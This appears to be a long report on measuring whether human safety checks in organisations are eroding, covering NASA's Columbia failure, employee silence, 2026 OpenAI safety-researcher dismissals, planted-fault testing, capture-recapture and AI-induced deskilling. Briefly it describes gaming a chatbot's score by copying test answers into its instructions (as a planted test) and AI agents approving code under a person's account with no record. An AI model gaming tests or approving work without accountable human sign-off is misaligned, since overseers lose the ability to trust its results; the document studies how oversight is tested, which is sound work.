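A piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch on 16 January 2003. NASA staff saw the strike the next day while studying film of the launch, and the head of their group asked for images of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three separate requests for images and eight other missed opportunities to learn about the damage. NASA never obtained the images. *Columbia* broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

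One of the requests came from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. Rocha sent it through the engineering department rather than the shuttle programme, which was running the mission. Because of that route, the request looked to the programme's managers like something engineers would find useful rather than something the mission needed. The chair of the mission management team heard that someone was seeking images and asked other managers whether there was a formal requirement for them. Nobody identified one, and NASA withdrew the request that had reached the military. The next day NASA told the military that the only problem the episode had revealed was a need for better coordination, so that requests came through official channels.

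Official channels stop ten people from asking the military for ten different things, and they let managers compare requests. But the managers used the route of this request as evidence of its importance. They would have learned much more from an informal check, a phone call to the engineers that would have taken a few minutes.

The wrong channel was only part of the reason. Managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights. Some doubted that the images would show enough detail, and some thought that nobody could repair a damaged wing in orbit anyway. The engineers also had to show that the images were necessary, which they could not do without the images. NASA later concluded in a study for the Board that if it had discovered the damage early enough, rescuing the crew with another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

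Structural secrecy also affected the engineers' analysis. They had to estimate the damage with a computer model meant for much smaller pieces of debris, and they knew the result was uncertain. The mission management team heard in a short spoken summary that the strike did not threaten the flight, but heard little about the uncertainty.

NASA's engineers understood early that the strike might be serious and kept asking, but the people at OpenAI who saw the first signs don't seem to have recognised how serious they were. A clearer route to senior managers would have helped Rocha a great deal, but it might not have helped a team that saw no reason to use it.

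### Danger and futility

After NASA withdrew the request, Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. Rocha told the Board that sending it would have meant jumping the chain of command. Structural secrecy doesn't explain why the e-mail went unsent, because Rocha had the information, knew what it meant and knew who should hear it.

In *Organizational Silence*, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) argue that people in some organisations come to share a belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. They trace this partly to managers who fear criticism and assume that they know best, or that staff who complain are acting out of self-interest. If such managers ignore a few warnings, others will hear about it and keep quiet, even if nobody is punished.

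The article is theoretical, but the same researchers and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Many feared that others would think badly of them. The sample was small, and one such occasion in a whole career is not very alarming, so the figure mainly shows that the experience is common.

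*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. Edmondson measured it with survey statements, including one about whether the team holds mistakes against people. Across 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did more of this performed better. The study can't show how much of the link is cause and effect, because a team that is doing well may also find it easier to talk about mistakes.

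Edmondson found that psychological safety differed between teams in the same company, so a company average could hide one frightened team. Psychological safety can also differ between people on the same team. For *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units and found that people in higher-status professions generally felt safer speaking up. The gap was smaller where the leading doctors invited and appreciated others' views. In an AI laboratory, a well-known researcher may feel free to question a release, while a contractor who labels data may have seen more of the model's answers but not feel free to speak.

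But a team can be comfortable discussing an oddity among themselves and never think of telling another team. If that happened in May at OpenAI, the team would have scored well on a psychological safety survey. There is no public evidence that fear kept either that team or the on-call staff quiet. And where people have spoken up and managers have ignored them, as *The New York Times* reports about the two e-mails, managers would have to change how they respond, because encouraging staff to be braver would not fix the problem.

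### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

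In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs. They say that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing policies for it as it went along. They write that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and they worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts.

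Each has described the reason they were given. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says the reason given was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says the reason was access to an executive's e-mail. According to the letter, OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when asked, and Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

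OpenAI, however, says that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and agreed with the letter's recommendations. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for the dismissals.

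The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it was trying to protect. The researchers know what they did, but may not know everything the investigators found. Both sides could also be describing the same conduct. A message to METR could help its investigation and still break a rule about sensitive information, especially if the rule was changing at the time.

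*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who support AI whistleblowers, treats the case as a warning against letting AI companies regulate themselves. The warning would be much stronger if OpenAI had fired the three for speaking up, but nobody has established that it did. The effect on other staff depends less on the real reason, because they will respond to what they believe happened. Even if every dismissal was justified, people who don't know the details may decide that contact with an outside evaluator is no longer worth the risk. A company that can't reveal its reasons could reduce this effect by stating clearly what staff may share from now on, and with whom.

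Korbak and colleagues also say in the letter that until the dismissals, OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If so, people felt free to speak at the time of the sighting in May and the advice in June, which makes it harder to blame the summer's failures on fear. Openness may have prevented other incidents that nobody knows about, but it wasn't enough to prevent this one.

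### How to tell whether people have gone quiet

Nobody has published evidence of how OpenAI's staff have behaved since October. The number of concerns they raise would be as hard to interpret as an accident count. A fall could mean fewer problems or less reporting, and a rise could mean that staff had become more willing to report.

Later incidents could provide better evidence. After each one, investigators could ask everyone involved when they first saw something odd, whom they told and, if they told no one, why. Of the people who noticed something, the share who told someone is the useful figure, because it doesn't depend directly on how many problems there were. Suppose eight out of ten told someone before the dismissals and four out of ten did afterwards. With such small groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. OpenAI would need to combine several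 incidents, including minor ones, before it could be confident that the share had fallen.

The way people raise concerns may change before the number of concerns does. If staff move from signed messages to an anonymous channel, or start copying in lawyers before they answer an outside evaluator, they are probably more worried about the consequences of speaking up. They might also go to reporters more often, which would make them seem more outspoken to outsiders while their managers heard less from them.

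An anonymous survey could ask people whether they would report a doubt about a colleague's project, and whether they think anyone would act on it. Asking both would help separate people who think reporting is dangerous from those who think it is futile. Results from before October would be essential for comparison, because people's memories of how free they used to feel may have changed since the dismissals. Suppose the share of safety staff who would speak up fell from 80% to 60%, while in the rest of the company it fell from 80% to 75%. The extra 15-point fall among safety staff would suggest that the dismissals affected the people closest to the case, but it would understate the total effect if the dismissals had frightened everyone else too.

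Public letters are weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for pacing AI development. If only 100 signed a similar letter now, the other 294 might be afraid, or they might have left, disagreed with the wording, or decided the company had already done what they wanted.

OpenAI could learn more by setting out, as the dismissed researchers asked, how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If people have become quiet because they don't know what is allowed, their contact with evaluators should recover once the rules are clear. If it stays low, they may not trust the company to follow its own rules. Someone would have to ask them why, and they would probably answer an outsider more frankly than their manager.

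## Testing directly whether checks still work

Surveys and interviews depend on what people say about their own behaviour. An organisation can also set up a situation in which a check ought to work and see whether it does. It can plant a fault for people to find, compare what two reviewers find independently, or remove something temporarily and see what changes. These tests take months or a few years, whereas the insurer might wait 60 years for an accident.

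### Planting faults

A seeded fault is a harmless error that someone plants to see whether a check catches it. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, H. D. Mills first suggested doing this with software. Mills wanted to estimate how many errors a program still contained, much as a biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by adding marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

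In a worked example from Steve McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997), a team plants 50 faults, and testers find 31 of them along with 600 real ones. If the testers find real faults at the same rate as planted ones (62%), the program had about 970 real faults and about 370 remain. The catch rate of 62% is more useful than the estimate of remaining faults for telling whether a check is weakening, because a company can compare it from one year to the next.

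The comparison is more accurate when the planted faults resemble real ones. If someone plants spelling mistakes in a program whose real problems are misunderstandings, the catch rate will be higher than it is for the real problems. Real faults from the past are usually better. For example, if the insurer's withdrawn chatbot instructions turn out to make the chatbot handle angry customers badly, someone could resubmit them as an ordinary change to a reviewer who doesn't know their history.

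Airports routinely plant faults to test the security officers who search X-ray images for weapons. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer spots it. Officers almost never see a real weapon, so without these tests they would get hardly any feedback. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of the inserted pictures must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

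*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. But 51 officers who rated a sample of 600 judged about a third of them unrealistic. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie on top of a purse, where no terrorist would put it. Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. The figure is therefore still informative, though the unrealistic images could distort it more if officers learned to look for oddities instead of weapons.

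A company can test several informal checks by planting faults. It can test hesitation by putting a dangerous step in routine work, as Anthropic did in its Claude Code experiment. The insurer could test doubt by copying some test answers into the chatbot's instructions and seeing whether anyone questions the sudden jump in its score. To test whether people pass on what they notice, the organisers could have a volunteer phone the call centre about an invented deadline, then record whether the chatbot team ever hears about it. It is harder to test whether people ask colleagues, because a fault that someone caught after a conversation looks the same in the results as one they caught alone, so the organisers would have to ask how the person found it.

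A planted fault tests whether people notice problems in the material they are given, but not whether they would look for problems elsewhere. Nobody had given the insurer's colleague the test conversations to inspect. The organisers could plant a fault in a file next to the one under review, but most people would have no reason to open it. A low catch rate might therefore be normal, and only a fall from an earlier rate would mean much.

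### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search artificial images of baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

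Experts at work seem to have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during the ordinary work.

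The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, and a cleaner comparison would need a clinic where half the real patients had cancer, which no hospital could arrange. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) raises a different objection, that many misses in laboratory searches are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. Letting reviewers take back an approval might therefore help. Making people wait before answering does not eliminate the effect, according to earlier research that Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

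A human check can weaken when the steps before it improve, because of the prevalence effect. If AI agents write better code, or an automated test removes most of the bad changes, reviewers see fewer faults and may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The effect may also have contributed to the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one dangerous command.

Planting faults makes them more common, so it can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. In another experiment, which used two targets, how much better students became at finding each target depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

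This helps a company keep its reviewers alert, but makes it harder to measure how alert they were already. If a company plants only coding errors, its reviewers may catch more of them without getting better at noticing that the chatbot misunderstands customers. Adding a second reviewer might also work better than planting errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

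### How many planted faults a company needs

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. The number of planted faults it needs in each period is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.6, and p is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The answer is 82 in each period, or 164 altogether. Smaller falls need many more:

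| Fall in the catch rate | Planted faults needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 23 |
| 80% to 50% | 39 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 |

The insurer's team makes 20 changes a week. If one of those changes each week contains a planted fault, each period takes 82 weeks and the whole comparison takes just over three years. The insurer could plant faults faster, but reviewers would soon expect them. If it already knew the old rate precisely from a long-running programme, it would need only about 36 new cases. Several teams could also pool their results, although an average might hide the loss of the check in one team.

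Release reviews are harder to test because the insurer makes only 50 releases a year. If it planted a fault in one release out of ten, it would need more than 16 years to collect 82 cases. It could instead ask reviewers to examine copies of old releases in a practice session, but they would know it was a test and would probably do better than usual, as the radiologists did in the laboratory.

A catch rate measured over a short period can be very misleading. If reviewers catch 10 of 13 planted faults in a quarter, the catch rate is 77%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%. If a dashboard showed this figure every quarter, the changes in it would mostly be due to chance.

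### Keeping the test harmless

A planted fault must not reach a customer even if every reviewer approves it. McConnell warns that teams commonly forget to remove planted faults or introduce new errors while removing them. He recommends planting each fault by adding only one or two lines of code, which can be deleted safely, and removing all the faults before final testing.

The mammogram study had stronger safeguards. The researchers gave the planted cases fictitious names and identity numbers, and blocked the cases from official interpretation. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report, the researchers revealed that the case was a test. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case during ordinary work.

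The insurer could similarly make its release software reject any change on a confidential list, whoever approved it. Two people should hold the list in case one is away. The planted faults should also be fairly harmless in case the block fails. This limits what the insurer can learn, because reviewers may check a change to the opening hours less carefully than one to the claims rules.

Staff need to know that the programme exists, but not where the faults are. It would be unfair to submit a planted fault under a colleague's name without their agreement. Reviewers should hear the result quickly, and managers should see rates for teams rather than individuals. If the scores affect pay, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted faults look like and to warn each other about them. Those warnings would spoil the test, even though the insurer wants people to warn each other about real faults.

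People may also start to dismiss real oddities as tests. To prevent this, the organisers could promise to confirm within minutes whether something is a test, and thank people for reporting it either way.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture–recapture estimates how many faults were missed, without planting any. A biologist using it catches some fish, marks them, returns them to the lake, and counts the marked fish in a second catch. The 1977 Air Force report credits M. Hyman with the software version, in which two people independently look for errors in the same program. Researchers introduced the method to formal software inspections in 1992 (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*).

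Suppose two of the insurer's engineers separately review a large change. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, and ten of the faults are on both lists. The second engineer found half of the first one's faults. If that engineer also found half of all the faults, there must be 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different faults, which leaves about five that neither engineer found. By the same estimate, the first engineer caught 67% of the real faults and the second caught 50%. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in how many faults the lists share. With 11 in common, about three faults would have been missed by both engineers, and with nine in common, about seven.

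Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the change also contains 20 faults that appear only with angry customers, and neither engineer would think of them. Their lists stay the same and the estimate is still 30, but the change has 50 faults and they have missed 25. The estimate is also too low, to a lesser degree, when some faults are easier to find than others. Both engineers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate.

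This is a common problem with real software. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. If the insurer's two engineers think alike, it should therefore read "five missed" as "probably at least five missed".

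If the reviewers work in very different ways, the estimate can be too high, because they find different faults and the overlap is small. Two of the pairs of reviewers described earlier show how badly this can mislead a manager. In both pairs, each reviewer catches 70 out of 100 errors:

| Pair of reviewers | Errors on both lists | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
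| Both catch the same 70 errors | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| One is strong on coding errors, the other on customer errors | 40 | about 22 | 0 |

A manager who trusted the estimate would choose the wrong pair. The estimate could also improve while a check was disappearing. Suppose both engineers start copying their findings from the same AI reviewer. Each submits the same 18 faults, so the formula gives a total of 18 and the dashboard shows no missed faults.

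Researchers have also applied capture–recapture to AI systems, for example to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that the method always needs an assumption that the data cannot test. It also needs a reliable way to tell whether two findings are the same fault. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) says this is often unclear in fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail). The insurer could guard against some shared blind spots by planting a few customer faults in the same change. If both engineers missed most of them, the insurer should not trust a low estimate.

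Capture–recapture is most useful for studying doubt and questions to colleagues, because it can show how much a second person adds. It can't measure hesitation, which produces no list of faults. To study the observations that people pass on, the insurer could compare the oddities in staff reports with those staff mention in later interviews. But people who report readily are probably also more open in interviews, so the estimate of what nobody mentioned would be too low.

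### Taking away the AI

In a withdrawal test, an organisation temporarily removes an aid or a person and looks at what changes. Removing an AI tool can show whether people are still able to do its work themselves. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen.

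Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after it, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of those after it, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

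One explanation is that doctors who get used to the AI's help look less carefully without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The fall was also larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

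When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the AI helps as much as earlier trials suggested, the rate should have been well above 28.4%. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

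A Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The measure was how often a doctor found a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining, of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
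|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss, if real, may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

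The trial does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial planned 688 examinations per phase for each group of doctors, which by the formula used above for planted faults gives only about an even chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced.

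Nobody has yet replicated the Polish result, and the Norwegian trial is too different and too imprecise to refute it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence inconsistent.

### Withdrawal tests in an AI company

A company can avoid some of these problems by planning ahead. If the insurer is about to introduce an AI code reviewer, it should first measure how many planted faults its engineers catch without one. It could later switch the AI off for randomly chosen code changes and measure again. Without the early measurement, it could still compare unaided reviews from one year to the next, but it wouldn't detect any skill that engineers lost in their first few months with the AI.

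Switching off a good AI reviewer would let more real faults through. A safer test leaves it running but hides its findings until the engineer has submitted a review. The insurer then learns what the engineer can do alone, and the AI's findings still arrive before the release. But engineers who know that the AI's findings will follow may look less carefully, so this test could exaggerate the loss of skill.

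Removing a person is more delicate, but it is the most direct way to find out what asking colleagues questions contributes. The insurer could randomly choose half of its low-risk changes and ask the people who wrote them not to discuss them with anyone. It would put every change through a staged release, in which a small share of customers get the new version first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose minor faults turn up at this stage in 4% of the undiscussed changes and 1% of the others. The insurer would need about 424 changes in each group to detect the difference reliably, which would take 42 weeks at 20 changes a week.

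A staged release limits the harm, but it can reveal only faults that appear quickly among a small number of customers. The insurer would learn very little from it about whether the conversations prevent rare disasters. To learn something about that, the insurer could have a colleague examine the undiscussed changes before they reach all customers, and record which ones the colleague would have stopped.

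Holidays and sick leave let a company see how work goes without a particular person, with no need to arrange a test. If releases go wrong more often when one engineer is away, that engineer may be doing checks that no job description mentions. But a company also does different work in holiday periods such as August, which could explain the difference, so planned absences on random days would be better evidence.

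Drills can test whether staff hesitate and pass on what they observe, without touching live systems. An AI laboratory could send its on-call staff an ambiguous alert from a copy of an evaluation when the person they normally consult is unavailable. The organisers would record whether anyone paused the run, how long it took, and whether the staff found someone on another team who had seen something similar. Such a drill could also test whether staff follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Staff should know that drills happen but treat every alert as real until the organisers say otherwise. A laboratory could run only a few drills a year, too few to measure a catch rate, but even one could reveal that nobody knew whom else to call.

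## Reading erosion from records, reports, surveys and observation

Planted faults and drills show how people respond to a problem that someone has set up. A company can also look for signs of erosion in everyday work by studying its records and near-miss reports, or by surveying, interviewing and watching staff. This avoids putting faulty changes into the system, but the evidence is harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance what the checks should have caught.

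### What an approval rate leaves out

The approval rate is one of the easiest figures to get from review software, but it is also one of the least informative. Suppose two of the insurer's reviewers each handled 1,000 changes last year, of which 30 were faulty, and each rejected 30. One read every change carefully, while the other hardly read them and rejected 30 at random to look thorough. Both would have an approval rate of 97%.

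| | Careful reviewer | Empty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Faulty changes rejected | 27 | 1 |
| Sound changes rejected | 3 | 29 |
| Faulty changes approved | 3 | 29 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |

The two reviewers differ in their catch rates, but the insurer can't calculate these from the approvals alone because nobody has marked which approved changes were faulty. It could ask another engineer to re-examine the 30 rejections and a random 200 approvals from each reviewer. The engineer should find about six faulty changes among the empty reviewer's approvals and probably none or one among the careful reviewer's. Re-examining only the rejections would be quicker and enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but it wouldn't show how many faulty changes they had approved. If 300 of the changes had been faulty, 27 correct rejections would mean a catch rate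 of only 9%.

An approval may not reflect a person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. In two weeks of October 2026, people and AI agents merged 263 changes into the company's main code, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

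Another engineer at the company approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The software recorded two ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix. A count of approvals would include both, even though the engineer had objected to the figure.

### Traces of attention and doubt

Other records are closer to the informal checks themselves, but a fall in any of them has at least two explanations:

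| Trace | What a fall may mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per reviewed line | Less careful reading | Simpler code, or checking outside the review software |
| Share of changes withdrawn after a question | Fewer useful questions | Better changes, or questions asked earlier |
| Decisions reversed after release | Fewer people noticing faults | Fewer faults |
| Launches delayed by an objection | Fewer objections, or managers ignoring them | Fewer risky launches |
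| Questions to people outside the team | Less asking | Better documentation, or answers from an AI model |

Comparing the share of changes withdrawn after a question with the number of faults customers report can help explain a fall in withdrawals. If the share falls from 8% to 2% and customers then report more faults, people have probably stopped asking useful questions. If customers report fewer faults, the changes may be better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that a company start from known defects and look up how much human and automated review each faulty piece of work had received, and how long the fault took to surface.

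Review time is easy to mismeasure. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) separates the time a change spends in review, which includes waiting, from the time reviewers spend actively looking at it. The habituation study by Yu and colleagues recorded only the total delay. Active time can also mislead, because a reviewer may leave the page open during lunch or do the real checking elsewhere. Reading time would be a poor measure of the effort of an engineer Manji describes, who ran a test five times on their own machine and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed.

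Records covering several years are more useful because they provide an earlier level for comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. The company reached it, while the share of changes that people merged and the share that undid earlier ones stayed roughly flat. But the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

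Reviewers had not necessarily become lazy, since the number of changes had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. By a rough calculation, for every 100 changes before the target, reviewers commented on 39 and let 61 through without comment. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 before, and reviewers commented on about 65 and let about 245 through without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Telling these reviewers to be more careful would probably achieve little unless they also had fewer changes to review.

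He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. By the end, AI tools reviewed about 84% of changes and may have caught much of what people used to catch. But the company's merge and reversal figures would not reveal defects that take a long time to appear, or incidents that nobody resolved by undoing a change.

Review can also become less thorough while remaining just as frequent. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and in 2026. But reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines on these changes fell to 46% of their early 2024 level, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

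Over the same period, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. If comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level on 2.83 times as much code, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30%. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups, but it suggests that people were spreading their attention over more code rather than giving less of it. How much this matters depends on the code, since repetitive lines need fewer comments than a new algorithm does.

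Missing records are also ambiguous. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written changes in popular public projects, but they counted silent approvals as no review because they couldn't tell the two apart.

An average can also hide opposite trends. Among the reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied, requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, but while 52% of these reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so. A company with similar figures would need to find out which of its reviewers had changed before it warned everyone about habituation.

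### Why better teams may report more errors

A near-miss report can describe a doubt or a lucky catch that leaves no trace in review software, if somebody chooses to write it. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors showed how much this choice can distort a count. Across eight hospital units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors.

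The figures came from forms that staff chose to fill in and from trained investigators who visited the units, asked about errors and read patients' records. But the investigators depended partly on what people were willing to tell them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes a nurse from a punitive unit who felt treated like a naughty toddler after making a mistake. Managers of the more open units talked to staff about mistakes they had made themselves.

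Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 20%. The second unit would look safer because it reports only four errors, compared with the first unit's eight.

Eight units are too few to show how common this pattern is. Later surveys are consistent with both parts of the explanation. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, a systematic review, summarises a survey of 576 South Korean nurses in which better team communication was associated with higher odds of reporting errors (odds ratio 1.82). In *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency*, the odds of medication errors were 48% lower for each extra point in nurses' comfort with speaking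 up. Open teams may therefore make fewer errors and report more of those they make. Both surveys questioned nurses only once, so they can't establish causation.

If the insurer's near-miss reports fall from 40 a year to 20, a count that doesn't depend on willingness to report can help show why. If the automated release test still stops as many errors as before, people are probably reporting less. If the number it stops has also halved, there may be fewer errors, at least of the kinds it can detect. The insurer could also read the reports. If people used to describe their own mistakes and now describe only other teams', they may have become afraid.

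### Confidential reporting in aviation and AI

Aviation has tried to make reporting safer. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can describe a hazard or mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA has no power to punish the people who report. Its analysts may phone them for details, but remove identifying information before publishing anything. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

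These reports are better for finding hazards than for counting them, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. The protection also gives a pilot more reason to report a possible violation than something odd that broke no rule. If a co-pilot's quick question prevented a mistake, neither pilot may think there is anything to report.

AI incident schemes mostly deal with more serious events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on news coverage, so it would not include the insurer's withdrawn chatbot instructions. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Such a report might describe an agent that caused serious harm, but probably not an employee's unease a month earlier.

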